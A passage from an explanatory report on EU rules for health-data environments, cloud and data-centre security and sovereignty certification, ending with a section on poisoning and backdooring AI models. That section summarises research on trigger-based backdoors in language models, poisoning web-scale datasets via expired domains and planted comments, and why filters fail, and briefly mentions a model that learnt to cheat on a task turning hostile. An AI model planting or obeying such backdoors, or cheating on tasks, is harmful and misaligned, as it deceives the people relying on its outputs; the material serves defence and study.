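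Users may take out results but not personal health data. Anyone who extracts personal data or tries to re-identify patients risks a fine of up to €20 million or, for a company, 4% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. An operator can check a table of average tumour sizes fairly easily, for example by looking for groups small enough to identify one patient. A trained model is much harder to check because, although it contains no list of patients, a confidentiality attack might still reconstruct some of the scans from it. Treating every model as an anonymous result could let personal data out, but refusing to release any models would make the environment useless for the team.

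The operator also cannot fully control what people remember or photograph. Lehväslaiho and colleagues accept that no technical measure can guarantee proper behaviour, and they warn that a cumbersome environment tempts users to copy information from the screen. They therefore strongly emphasise training.

Their position on logging is less convincing. They consider logs of users' individual actions an intrusion on privacy and too large to be useful, so the general requirement covers only access and data transfers. If a researcher ran hundreds of narrow searches to single out one patient and read the answer on the screen, these logs might show only an ordinary session. Yet the legal definition requires the operator to be able to supervise all processing, and the project's own list of operator duties, as published by the Dutch organisation Health-RI, includes "traceability of all operations".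 The Commission could settle this in its binding rules on these environments.

### How far implementation has come

The regulation has been in force since March 2025. The Commission has until March 2027 to adopt the main implementing acts, and most of the rules on secondary use do not apply until March 2029. For some types of data, including genomic data, the rules apply from March 2031, according to Chambers' legal guide *Final EHDS Regulation Adopted*.

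TEHDAS2 approved its specification on 24 February 2026. It is expert advice without legal force, meant partly to help the Commission write the implementing act on secure processing environments. Lehväslaiho and colleagues avoided prescribing products or detailed configurations, so an operator that follows the specification will not automatically comply with the law. Their requirements for connecting several environments go beyond the regulation, and they describe computing across such a network as an active area of research.

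Countries also have to build the institutions. The Dutch project HDAB-NL, for example, has four years to set up the national access body and its digital services. The university team could apply in one country well before all three are ready. For cross-border projects, the regulation allows access bodies to use an environment the Commission provides, which might help where a country has no suitable environment of its own.

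### Weaker rules in other data spaces

The EU also supports common data spaces in other sectors, such as energy, mobility and agriculture. The health data space was the first to get its own regulation, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas. In the other sectors, participants generally rely on contracts, shared technical rules and general laws such as the GDPR and NIS2. The Data Governance Act allows public bodies to require a secure processing environment when they open up protected data, but private companies that exchange data do not normally have to use one. If they choose to use one, Article 73 does not apply to it, according to Lehväslaiho and colleagues.

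If the water utility shared its pressure readings through such a data space, another company might receive a copy. The contract could forbid resale and require deletion, but the utility would have little means of checking. This is often a sensible compromise, because pressure readings are less sensitive than medical scans and a company that needs live data to prevent a burst pipe cannot wait three months for a permit. It is harder to defend if someone combines the readings with household meter data and maps of the pipes. Together, the data sets could show where an attack on the network would cut off the most households, though none would show this alone.

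## Security requirements for cloud services and data centres

The hypothetical hospitals rent the machines they use to train and run their tumour model, so they and the cloud provider share the work of securing it. How they divide the work depends on the type of cloud service the hospitals rent. European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing for members of the Parliament, uses ENISA's three types. Infrastructure customers rent virtual machines, storage or networks and install the operating system themselves. Platform customers get ready-made tools for running their own applications. The third type is a finished application, such as office software.

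The table shows the usual division, although a contract can change it.

| Task | Rented machines | Platform | Finished application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard the building, power supply and servers | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Separate customers who share a machine | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Update the operating system | Hospitals | Provider | Provider |
| Secure the AI software and the model | Hospitals | Provider for the tools, hospitals for their own code and model | Provider |
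| Decide who gets an account and what it can open | Hospitals | Hospitals | Hospitals |
| Choose and check the scans that go in | Hospitals | Hospitals | Hospitals |

The last two tasks always stay with the customer. If a hospital administrator accidentally makes the archive of scans public, the provider's guards and firewalls will not stop the leak. Other tasks go undone because the customer or the provider misunderstands who is responsible for them. For example, a rented machine may come with AI software already installed, and the hospitals may assume that the provider will keep it updated even though the contract makes this their own job.

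A service may also involve several providers. The seller of an application may rent machines from a cloud company, which rents space from a data-centre operator. ENISA's *Technical Implementation Guidance* for such providers (Moulinos and Theocharidou, 2025) states that a company remains fully accountable for the services it gets from its suppliers. The cloud company therefore can't excuse an outage by blaming the data-centre operator.

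Encryption only partly protects the hospitals' scans from the cloud provider. The hospitals can encrypt stored scans with keys that the provider does not have, but a model normally has to read the scans unencrypted during training. Someone who controls the machine might copy them at that point. Some processors keep a program's memory encrypted while it runs, which is called confidential computing, but the hospitals then have to trust the maker of the chip.

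### The technical rules under NIS2

Most organisations under NIS2 get their detailed duties from national law. The European Commission set the requirements for cloud providers, data-centre operators and several other digital services that work across borders in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690, which has applied directly in every member state since November 2024. Its annex draws on general standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 and has thirteen chapters, including ones on risk management, suppliers, access control and physical security.

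Some of the rules are stricter than the standards for AI. ETSI's EN 304 223 only recommends that operators analyse their logs, but the implementing regulation requires providers to review logs regularly for unusual trends. Where appropriate, the logs must record everything administrators do, any change to backup files, and any pause in logging. Providers must also back up the logs and protect them from alteration. This would make it harder to falsify logs, as happened in the attack on a Hadoop server that Damiani and colleagues cite.

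Backups must be on a different network from the main system and far enough away to survive a disaster there. Providers have to check the copies regularly and practise restoring them.

The European Commission requires providers to decide how strongly to encrypt each class of asset, in storage and in transit, and to manage keys from creation to destruction. It does not prescribe an algorithm, which keeps the rule from going out of date but means that two providers could comply with quite different levels of protection.

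Many of the regulation's requirements apply only "where appropriate", "where applicable" or "to the extent feasible", and a provider that skips one must document its reasons. Very small companies can use other measures instead. For instance, a firm with too few people to separate conflicting duties can have its managers supervise the work more closely.

Providers also set their own risk tolerance and may weigh the cost of a measure against its benefit. EN 304 223 has a similar weakness, but for cloud and data centre providers the European Commission limits this discretion by requiring them to consider the societal and economic impact of incidents. A provider that hosts hospital systems could hardly justify weak protection by arguing that an outage would cost it very little.

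The regulation requires independent reviews but not an outside certificate. A provider's own staff can carry out the reviews if they are outside the line of authority of the people they review. National authorities supervise the result.

These rules treat AI computing like any other computing. They protect stored model weights against a break-in, but do not specifically address theft through queries to the model. NIS2 excludes data centres that a company runs only for its own use, so an AI developer that trains its models in such a data centre is not a data-centre provider under these rules. If the model poses systemic risk, Article 55 of the AI Act still requires the developer to protect the building.

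### Crisis management, from legal text to evidence

For each requirement, ENISA's guidance gives advice, examples of evidence and sometimes extra tips. Crisis management illustrates this well because the legal text is short. Suppose the cooling fails during a heatwave, and the provider has to shut down the hall that runs the hospitals' tumour model. The table combines the regulation with suggestions from Moulinos and Theocharidou.

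| Subject | Legal requirement | ENISA's advice | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles | Assign roles to staff and, where appropriate, suppliers, with specific steps to follow | Have management approve the process, and decide how to declare a crisis and activate the team | The approved process; proof that staff know whom to contact |
| Communication | Provide appropriate means of communication with the authorities | Define how to escalate a problem | A communication plan with message templates and current contact details |
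| Security during the crisis | Apply appropriate measures to keep systems secure | Prepare emergency and fallback procedures, such as a temporary site | A list of backup systems and supplies; records of exercises and what they revealed |

The last requirement is easy to overlook. Staff trying to cool a server hall may prop open its doors, and engineers moving customers to another site may share an administrator's password to save time, either of which an intruder could exploit.

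No fixed set of documents is guaranteed to satisfy an auditor. Moulinos and Theocharidou stress that the guidance is not binding and that following all of it does not prove compliance. Providers can use other methods or evidence. National authorities decide how much to ask for, and the guidance warns that demanding every listed item would be "a very strict approach to supervision".

The items also differ in value. A communication plan shows only that the provider has a plan. The record of an exercise in which half the phone numbers turned out to be wrong, and proof that the provider corrected them, are much better evidence of how the provider would cope with a real incident.

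Companies can reuse work they have done for other standards. ENISA has published a table that links each requirement to ISO/IEC 27001, the US NIST framework, national frameworks and others. The links show where texts cover the same subject, but Moulinos and Theocharidou caution against treating them as proof that one text fully covers another. An ISO certificate would help the provider in the example, but an authority could still ask to see its crisis exercises.

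### Physical security and EN 50600

The implementing regulation's chapter on buildings requires providers to use security perimeters and entry controls and to monitor their premises continuously for intruders. Where appropriate, they must also protect their facilities against power failures, arrange emergency supplies such as generator fuel, and monitor conditions such as temperature. In a recital, the European Commission suggests flood sensors, fire-resistant materials and a separate fire compartment for the data centre. These provisions do not specify wall thickness or the number of power lines a building needs.

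CENELEC developed the EN 50600 series for data-centre facilities, with separate parts on construction, power, cooling, cabling, security systems and operation. Like EN 304 223, it is voluntary and gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

The EN 50600 series divides a site into areas with four protection classes for physical access. Class 1 areas, such as car parks, are open or nearly open to the public. Class 2 areas are for authorised staff and visitors, and class 3 areas are for specified people only. Class 4 areas are restricted to specified employees with an identified need to be there. The more sensitive areas lie inside the less sensitive ones, so an intruder would have to pass several barriers to reach a disk holding, for example, hospital scans. The series also covers protection against fire and other hazards.

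A separate scale of four availability classes describes how well the power supply and other systems withstand failures. In the lowest class, a single fault can stop the data centre. In the highest class, the equipment keeps running despite a fault, even when part of the system is down for maintenance.

Separate scales for availability and protection are useful for AI because a system can need a low class on one and a high class on the other. If engineers save their progress regularly, a power cut during training loses them some hours of work, so a low availability class may be acceptable. Valuable weights stored on the same machines would still justify the highest protection class. Availability matters much more for the finished tumour model, because doctors need it all day.

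### The EU certification scheme that stalled

A hospital can't inspect a data centre in another country, so it depends on someone else's assessment. The EU Cybersecurity Certification Scheme for Cloud Services (EUCS) was supposed to provide one that every member state would recognise. The Commission asked ENISA for the scheme in 2019, and ENISA published a draft in December 2020. The draft used the Cybersecurity Act's three assurance levels: "basic" for known, simple attacks, "substantial" for attackers with limited skills and resources, and "high" for capable attackers with significant resources.

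A dispute about law held up the scheme. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can order a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the data is in Europe. If the hospitals stored their scans in Frankfurt with an American company's subsidiary, a US order to the parent company could in principle cover the scans. The provider might then have to break either American or European law.

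France wanted the highest level of the scheme to require immunity from such laws, and drafts from 2022 and 2023 included restrictions on foreign control. The Netherlands, Ireland and Sweden were among the countries that objected. Opponents argued that the restrictions would shut out major providers for reasons unrelated to their technical security. Supporters replied that technical security does not protect data if a court can order the provider to hand it over.

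Both sides had a point, because they disagreed partly about what a security certificate is for. Testing a cloud provider's firewalls and updates can't establish who can give orders to its directors. But a European-owned cloud with poor security may expose data to far more people than a well-run American one.

A March 2024 draft of the scheme removed the immunity requirements and asked providers to disclose where they process data and which laws apply to them, but the dispute continued. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed in June 2026, still describes the scheme as unadopted and announces that work on it will resume. The Commission has concluded from the preparatory work that certification should cover cybersecurity and that a separate law should cover sovereignty, by which it means control over data and services free from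 foreign interference.

In the meantime, CEN has turned the draft's security requirements into a technical specification, CEN/TS 18026, which the European Commission lists among the sources for its NIS2 rules.

### France's and Germany's schemes

National schemes have filled the gap, and they differ in how they deal with foreign law. France's SecNumCloud, run by the national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, combines technical requirements with limits on ownership. The provider must have its seat in the EU and keep data there, and non-EU shareholders may hold no more than 24% each and 39% together. The rules allow American technology. S3NS, a subsidiary of the French defence company Thales whose cloud is built on Google's software, obtained the qualification in December 2025.

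Germany's C5, a catalogue of criteria from the federal cybersecurity agency BSI, does not limit who can own a provider. An auditor examines the provider's controls and writes a report, which customers read and judge. A type 1 report covers the design of the controls at one point in time, and a type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period. Providers must disclose their jurisdiction and how they handle requests from authorities. German law generally requires a C5 report for cloud services that process patients' data for healthcare providers, so any German hospitals in the example would probably need one.

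In 2021, BSI added AIC4, a catalogue for AI services in the cloud. It builds on C5 and covers subjects such as data quality, robustness, reliability, explainability and bias. An auditor would examine, for example, how a provider tests its model against manipulated inputs. AIC4 is the only one of the four schemes to deal specifically with model behaviour, but it predates today's chatbots and AI agents.

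| | EUCS | SecNumCloud | C5 | AIC4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Draft | In use | In use | Published in 2021 |
| Result | Certificate at one of three levels | Qualification from ANSSI | Auditor's report | Auditor's report |
| Foreign law | Disclosure in the 2024 draft | Limits on ownership and control | Disclosure | Relies on C5 |
| Attacks on AI models | No specific criteria | No specific criteria | No specific criteria | Robustness and data criteria |

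A provider that sells across Europe may therefore need several assessments of the same service. The French and German results are also hard to compare. A C5 report can include serious findings, so a customer learns little from knowing only that a provider "has C5".

### Four levels of sovereignty

On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act. It is not yet law, and the Parliament and the Council can still change it. Under the proposal, a provider that wants to sell cloud services to public bodies would apply for recognition at one of four "Union assurance levels". The requirements below come from the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026).

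| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | By the provider itself | Independent audit | Independent audit | Independent audit |
| Cybersecurity | "State-of-the-art" standards | EU certificate, at least "substantial" | EU certificate, at least "substantial" | EU certificate, "high" |
| Staff and support | Support from outside the EU allowed, with safeguards | Staff in the EU; support only from within it | Staff must be EU citizens; support staff must live in the EU | As for level 3 |
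| Foreign control of the provider | Allowed, with one condition | Allowed if the provider can prevent foreign access and disruption | Not allowed, except from approved countries | Not allowed |
| Foreign software | No specific controls | Code audits of security components and a plan for replacing them | As for level 2 | No foreign control over its development |

At every level, the provider must have its seat in the EU. Data must also stay in the EU, although at the first three levels a customer can explicitly require otherwise. Foreign-controlled providers can qualify for level 1 only if their home country does not require them to report software vulnerabilities to its authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has had such a rule since 2021, and it could give the state early knowledge of ways into other people's systems.

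Level 2 requires more than a promise to store data locally. The provider must show that its foreign owner can't read customers' data, interrupt the service or make the provider enforce another country's sanctions. It must also block any feature in foreign software that could disable the system remotely, and give the auditor a list of its software components, known as a bill of materials.

The EU scheme needed for the certificate requirement does not exist yet, so providers can use national certificates in the meantime. In countries without national certificates, providers must show that they meet the highest cybersecurity standards under EU law. The European Commission suggests a certificate under CEN/TS 18026 as one form of evidence. A French provider using SecNumCloud and a competitor elsewhere using a less demanding assessment could therefore both reach level 3.

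Auditors would check much more than cybersecurity. The suggested evidence includes leases, payroll records, shareholder lists and diagrams of data flows. An auditor must not have audited the same provider under these rules in the previous ten years, and someone must review the audit every year. National authorities would then have 60 days to assess an application, and other countries would have 60 days to object, not counting time spent on requests for more information.

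Levels 2 to 4 add one AI-specific safeguard, which bars anyone from using data generated by use of the service to train an AI system that a foreign state or company operates. The levels contain no AI-specific tests for poisoning or adversarial examples, so a level 4 cloud could host a badly compromised model.

Level 4 could also be very difficult to reach for AI training. The annex excludes hardware, so a provider could use American chips. But it covers software, and Nvidia controls the development of much of the software needed to use its chips for AI. Read literally, the ban on foreign control over software development could make those chips unusable at level 4.

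### Whom the proposal would bind

Public bodies and EU institutions would have to buy recognised services. Within a year of the law entering into force, and every two years after that, member states would have to assess which public activities "contribute to the preservation of public order" and need level 2, 3 or 4 services. The assessment would cover sectors such as health, energy, water, defence, policing and justice. Other public bodies would have to use level 1 services.

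If the hypothetical hospitals are public and their country decides that cancer diagnosis needs level 2, they could buy only from providers at level 2 or above. If their existing provider did not qualify, they would have to switch within a reasonable period of at most twelve months. It could be difficult to move a large archive of scans, and a model whose software relies on one provider's tools, in that time.

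Public bodies could depart from the rules in exceptional cases, for example if no recognised service met their needs or if compliance would be disproportionately expensive. Eubelius' *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* points out that the proposal does not define disproportionate cost. The proposed Industrial Accelerator Act presumes that costs are disproportionate when they differ by more than 25%. Without a similar figure, buyers could use the exception too freely, or avoid it for fear that a competitor would sue.

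Private companies would have no general duty to buy recognised services. Those in highly critical sectors, such as water utilities, could carry out similar assessments voluntarily, but the European Commission would gain the power to require assessments and protective measures from them in specific circumstances.

### Discrimination or the status quo

The European Commission bases its case on Europe's dependence on non-EU cloud providers. Three non-EU companies control over 70% of the European cloud market, and the share of European providers fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. Foreign governments could demand data or cause a service to stop. The Commission argues that earlier remedies did too little. Enforcement of data protection law improved contracts but led to few changes of provider, and storing data in Europe solved only part of the problem.

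According to Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*, a leading American AI model was abruptly suspended nine days after the Commission presented its plans. The suspension supports the general worry about dependence better than it supports the four levels. A customer who uses a model through its developer's interface loses access when the developer switches it off, no matter who owns the cloud that runs the customer's other software.

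According to European Parliament Research, several stakeholders, mostly from outside the EU, consider the proposal discriminatory and worry about market access. The technology trade association CCIA set out its position in *Making the Cloud and AI Development Act work* (2026), whose subtitle includes "preserving choice". The complaint is strongest for levels 3 and 4, which normally exclude a foreign-owned provider even if its security is excellent and it has never handed over a European customer's data.

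The Commission describes its framework as non-discriminatory because companies from partner countries can qualify if they meet the criteria. For level 3, their home country must satisfy six conditions, including having an EU decision that recognises its data protection as adequate, no powers to force a provider to cut off customers, and a procurement market open to European clouds. The United States would struggle to meet the condition on cutting off customers as long as it can make American companies enforce its sanctions.

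Zuzanna Warso of the think tank Open Future and Irion (2026) make the opposite criticism in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*. They expect the proposal to preserve the status quo, because about 70% of public-sector activities would need only level 1, and because level 2 would still allow "sovereign cloud" offers that involve American companies. According to the University of Amsterdam's *EU plan for cloud and AI falls short on digital autonomy* (2026), the Commission estimates that only 10% of use cases would need the levels that exclude foreign providers.

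If both figures refer to the same set of activities, about 20% would fall under level 2, and American providers could compete for roughly 90% of the total. This makes it hard to describe the proposal as closing the market. It also supports the view that the proposal would change little, unless the remaining 10% includes unusually large contracts.

Warso and Irion also fear that the levels will act as a ceiling. Irion told the university that the rules could even stop public bodies from choosing a European alternative. A level 1 buyer could presumably accept a level 2 service, since it must also meet all the level 1 criteria, but the text is less clear on whether that buyer could insist on level 2. For innovative services, public buyers would have to consider a bidder's contribution to the European cloud and AI industry, which would give them some room to favour local companies.

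The two researchers want to remove the public-order condition or at least define it broadly. This might make the law more effective but harder to defend. The World Trade Organization's procurement agreement has an exception for measures necessary to protect public order, and the Commission probably chose its wording with such exceptions in mind. Restrictions on a school's lunch-booking system would be much harder to justify on those grounds than restrictions on a police database.

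They also object that the ban covers data generated by using the service, but does not expressly cover everything a customer uploads or stop a provider from training its own AI on customers' data within the EU. The suggested audit evidence is broader and includes contract terms that allow the provider to process data only to deliver the service, not to improve its models. But the European Commission describes that list of evidence as indicative, so the objection still applies until the criterion itself has the same wording.

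Critics also object to the exclusion of hardware, which matters especially for AI because training clusters consist largely of specialised foreign chips. Including hardware now might leave public bodies with no cloud suitable for large models. A duty to identify these dependencies and plan for shortages would be easier to meet than a ban.

European telecoms operators are more favourable. Their association, Connect Europe (2026), welcomes common sovereignty criteria and asks for them to be "ambitious but proportionate". Its members sell sovereign cloud services and would benefit from more demand for them.

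### New data centres, AI factories and gigafactories

The proposal is also meant to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Countries would designate acceleration zones in which authorities must decide on permits within twelve months. The criteria for choosing the zones include power, networks, waste heat and environmental effects, but not physical security or cybersecurity. Data-centre projects could qualify as "strategic" without meeting a particular level of either. NIS2 would apply to a commercial data centre once it operates, but by then it may be expensive to move a wall or add a second route for the power cables. Requiring an EN 50600 protection class at the permit stage would be one way to avoid such late changes.

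AI factories are EU-supported centres that give companies and researchers access to supercomputers and help using them. Gigafactories are planned facilities of the same kind for much larger models. In its proposal, the European Commission mentions both as sources of computing power but sets no security conditions for them. The four assurance levels would not automatically apply either, because they concern cloud services for public bodies, and a start-up training a model at an AI factory is not a public body.

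An operator that provides cloud or data-centre services can still fall under general law, including NIS2 and its implementing regulation. Much else depends on the operator's terms of use, unless Article 55 of the AI Act applies to the model.

Those terms matter because supercomputers often work differently from commercial clouds. Many teams may run jobs on the same cluster and keep their files in one shared storage system, where account permissions separate each team's data. A start-up with valuable model weights would need to ask who administers those permissions, whether it can encrypt its files with its own keys, and how soon the operator deletes the files after the project ends.

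## Data poisoning and model poisoning

A model can learn from false data even on well-secured machines. How much a security standard can help depends on how much false data an attacker needs and whether anyone can find it in time.

### How false examples change a model

During training, software shows a model many examples and adjusts its weights so that its answers fit them better. The procedure treats true and false examples alike. Suppose an attacker adds scans of tumours to the hospitals' archive, each labelled "healthy" and with a small mark in one corner. The model can fit these scans most easily by treating the mark as a sign of health. The finished model still finds tumours in ordinary scans but misses them in scans with the mark.

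Mathematically, this is a problem with two levels. Let C be the set of clean examples, P the set of poisoned ones and θ the model's weights. The loss ℓ(θ, z) measures how badly a model with weights θ fits an example z. Training solves the inner problem:

θ*(P) = the θ that minimises Σ ℓ(θ, z) over all z in C and P

The attacker solves the outer problem:

Choose P, with at most k examples, to maximise A(θ*(P))

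Here A measures the attacker's success, such as the share of marked scans that the model classifies as healthy. An attacker who wants to stay hidden also requires that accuracy on ordinary scans not fall. In model poisoning, the attacker changes θ or the training procedure directly and may need no false examples.

Because the loss is a sum over all examples, a large clean set C generally outweighs a small poisoned set P when their examples contradict each other. If 10 out of 1,000 similar scans have a false label, 99% of the evidence is still correct. But if only 10 scans have the mark and all of them are falsely labelled "healthy", all the evidence about the mark is false, and adding a million scans without the mark would not change that.

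### Aims and points of entry

Some attackers try to degrade a model's overall performance, for example by swapping labels at random. This usually takes a lot of poisoned data, and ordinary accuracy tests can reveal it. Others want a targeted error, such as a wrong answer about one person or one image. Backdoors are the hardest to notice because the model behaves normally until a hidden trigger appears. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists image patterns, words, sentences and writing styles that have served as triggers.

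Attackers can poison a language model's training data at different stages. Pretraining, the first and longest stage, uses data largely from the public web, far too much for anyone to read. Fine-tuning, which adapts a pretrained model to a task, uses much less data, but contractors or users often supply it, and less training follows that could weaken the poison's effect.

Poisoned documents that a chatbot looks up do not change the model's weights, so removing the documents ends the effect. This makes the damage easier to undo, but it can still be serious while it lasts. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), the attack succeeded 69.2% of the time with three poisoned documents per question, although about a third of the successful attacks failed when the question was reworded.

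Model poisoning happens mostly during updates or in federated learning, according to a guide by Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025). In federated learning, several organisations train copies of a model on their own data and combine the resulting changes. Hospitals might choose this method to avoid sharing patients' scans. One dishonest hospital could then send in a manipulated update, and the others could not check for false scans because they never see that hospital's data.

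### How poison gets into web data

Most research on poisoning had assumed that an attacker could alter the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined whether this was realistic. Many large image data sets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the domains expire, and whoever buys them can change what later users download. For $60, an attacker could have poisoned 0.01% of LAION-400M, a data set of about 400 million images.

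That was more than an attack needed. In a simulation on their own copy of the data set, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, and made a model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. They also found that a malicious edit to Wikipedia could remain in the snapshots used for training even if volunteers reverted it within minutes. They searched for signs that anyone had already exploited lapsed websites in this way and found none.

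The main defence they proposed was a cryptographic hash for each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. Six of the ten data sets they studied adopted this, but three that appeared after the first version of their paper still had no hashes. Hash checks also reject images with harmless changes, such as resizing. For snapshots, they suggested collecting pages in random order, or holding back recent edits until moderators have had time to check them.

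Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied a route that does not require control of a website: public comments. They did not post anything on real sites but simulated the process on pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Comments appeared on 3.4% of the pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages containing them then passed the filters for language and quality:

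0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

This is a small share of the web, but about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training data set. The filters removed most of the pages, but not because of the poison, since pages with ordinary comments passed only slightly more often, at 7.2%. The estimate comes from a single set of filters and may be too high if websites block automated comments in ways that are not visible in the saved pages.

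### Why a percentage limit fails

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters each. For the main comparison, they trained each model on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

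The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Earlier researchers had usually assumed that an attacker needed a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 0.1% would have been about 155,000 documents of the same length.

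The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That is about 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model. The table shows what a standard would allow if it treated training data as safe when less than 0.001% of it was poisoned.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents a 0.001% limit would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
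| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 71 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | 238 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 833 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1,548 |

The limit would protect the smallest model, because it would allow only 71 poisoned documents and the attack failed with 100. For the next size, it would allow a number between 100 and 250, which the researchers did not test. For the two largest models, it would allow several times as many documents as the attack needed. A limit of p allows p × T ÷ 1,680 documents, where T is the number of training tokens. This allowance grows with T, but the number of documents an attacker needs hardly changes, so a limit of 0.001% stops working above about 42 billion tokens. If the finding holds for much larger models, the same limit would allow about 89,000 documents in a training run of 15 trillion tokens.

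Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues taught an existing model to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. A company like the one in the water example therefore can't count on a bigger archive of sensor data to dilute an attack.

The experiments have limits. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and more complex ones may need more examples. The models were far smaller than today's leading ones, and the researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive realistic safety training.

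### When clean data makes a poison stronger

A year later, *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reported cases in which diluting poisoned data with clean data strengthened the effect of the poisoning. In one experiment, a model instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists written for other users to the training data, the fine-tuned model answered in German for 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and for none of the others.

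Longer training did not explain the effect, because a model trained on the poisoned lists for the same number of steps never used German. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and was zero when all of them were poisoned.

The same pattern appeared without any hidden signal in the text. Clarke and colleagues trained a small image classifier on 500 digits with a white patch and a false label of 7. The classifier then misread 9.8% of patched digits other than 7 as 7. The rate rose to 60.5% after the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch. In a third experiment, training on examples of an assistant cheating on a task made a language model give harmful or hostile answers in 6.7% of cases when it received the instruction used in training. With the same instruction, the rate was 15.7% once clean examples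 made up most of the data.

Their proposed explanation is a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name) always occur together, so training can attribute the behaviour to either. It tends to attribute it to the task, which has no effect in an ordinary conversation. Clean examples show the task without the behaviour, which leaves the trigger as the better explanation. The share of the behaviour that the model picks up is

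L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c))

where nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 to 1 depending on how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is about 0.03. With 100,000 closely matching clean examples it is about 0.76, close to the 72% they observed. With unrelated clean data, q is 0 and L stays at 0.03.

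The formula is only a partial explanation, because it cannot account for another small model that learnt German from 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean data. The language experiments used two small models and data the researchers had constructed. Still, they show that a data set can pass a test on its own but produce a backdoor when a developer combines it with something harmless.

A fixed number of documents would not be a reliable limit either. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used innocent-looking answers to give models a preference for a chosen person, country or religion. The percentage of poisoned examples mattered more than the count in their experiments, where 2,000 out of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. The amount an attacker needs depends on the intended behaviour, the other data and the stage of training, so any single limit would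 be hard to set in a standard.

### How well defences work

Developers can counter poisoning before, during or after training. Filtering the data beforehand avoids wasting an expensive training run. A good filter removes most of the poisoned data and little of the clean data.

Some recent filters do very well against the attacks they were built to catch. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for captioned images, caught an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples across 19 data sets and discarded 5.4% of the clean ones. The best competing filter caught 46.9% and discarded 23.0%. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026) describes a filter for voice commands that removed over 98% of the poisoned recordings in most tests and at most 8% of the clean ones.

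Even such high rates may not be enough. In one of the voice tests, the filter removed 99% of the poison but left 54 examples, and a few dozen were enough to raise the attack's success rate sharply. The classifier's ordinary accuracy stayed at about 95%, so a routine accuracy test would have missed the problem. Similarly, if a text filter caught 98.4% of poisoned documents, an attacker who planted about 15,600 would still get 250 through.

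Filters do much worse when poisoned data looks normal. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language model judge on fine-tuning data from the public, and most configurations found none of the poisoned examples. *SilentRetrieval* tested a GPT-4-based filter on retrieved documents, and it caught between 14.2% and 89.3% of the poisoned ones, depending on the attack. Simple filters alone were insufficient in that study, and the best protection combined document checks with limits on how much any single document could influence the answer.

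Draganov and colleagues gave the defender unrealistic advantages by telling a language model exactly how the attack worked and what its target was. They asked the model to remove suspicious examples, but it caught between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned ones. The same kind of filter caught every poisoned example in several older attacks, so the method can work. Having another model rewrite every answer helped more, but not reliably. It cut the attack's success rate from 78% to 24% in one case, and the rate rose from 36% to 52% in another.

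Auditing the finished model was more promising for simple attacks. Asking the model directly about its preferences raised suspicion in every test of the basic attack, but also in 30% of tests on a clean model. Direct questions worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger, because an auditor has to guess the trigger or something close to it.

Removing the trigger from the data can work if the defender knows what it is. When Clarke and colleagues deleted the names from their number lists, the German answers disappeared in all nine versions of the experiment. A real defender would not know which feature to delete. Clarke and colleagues suggest standardising anything that identifies a source, such as templates or tags, before combining data from several places, but they have not tested this as a defence.

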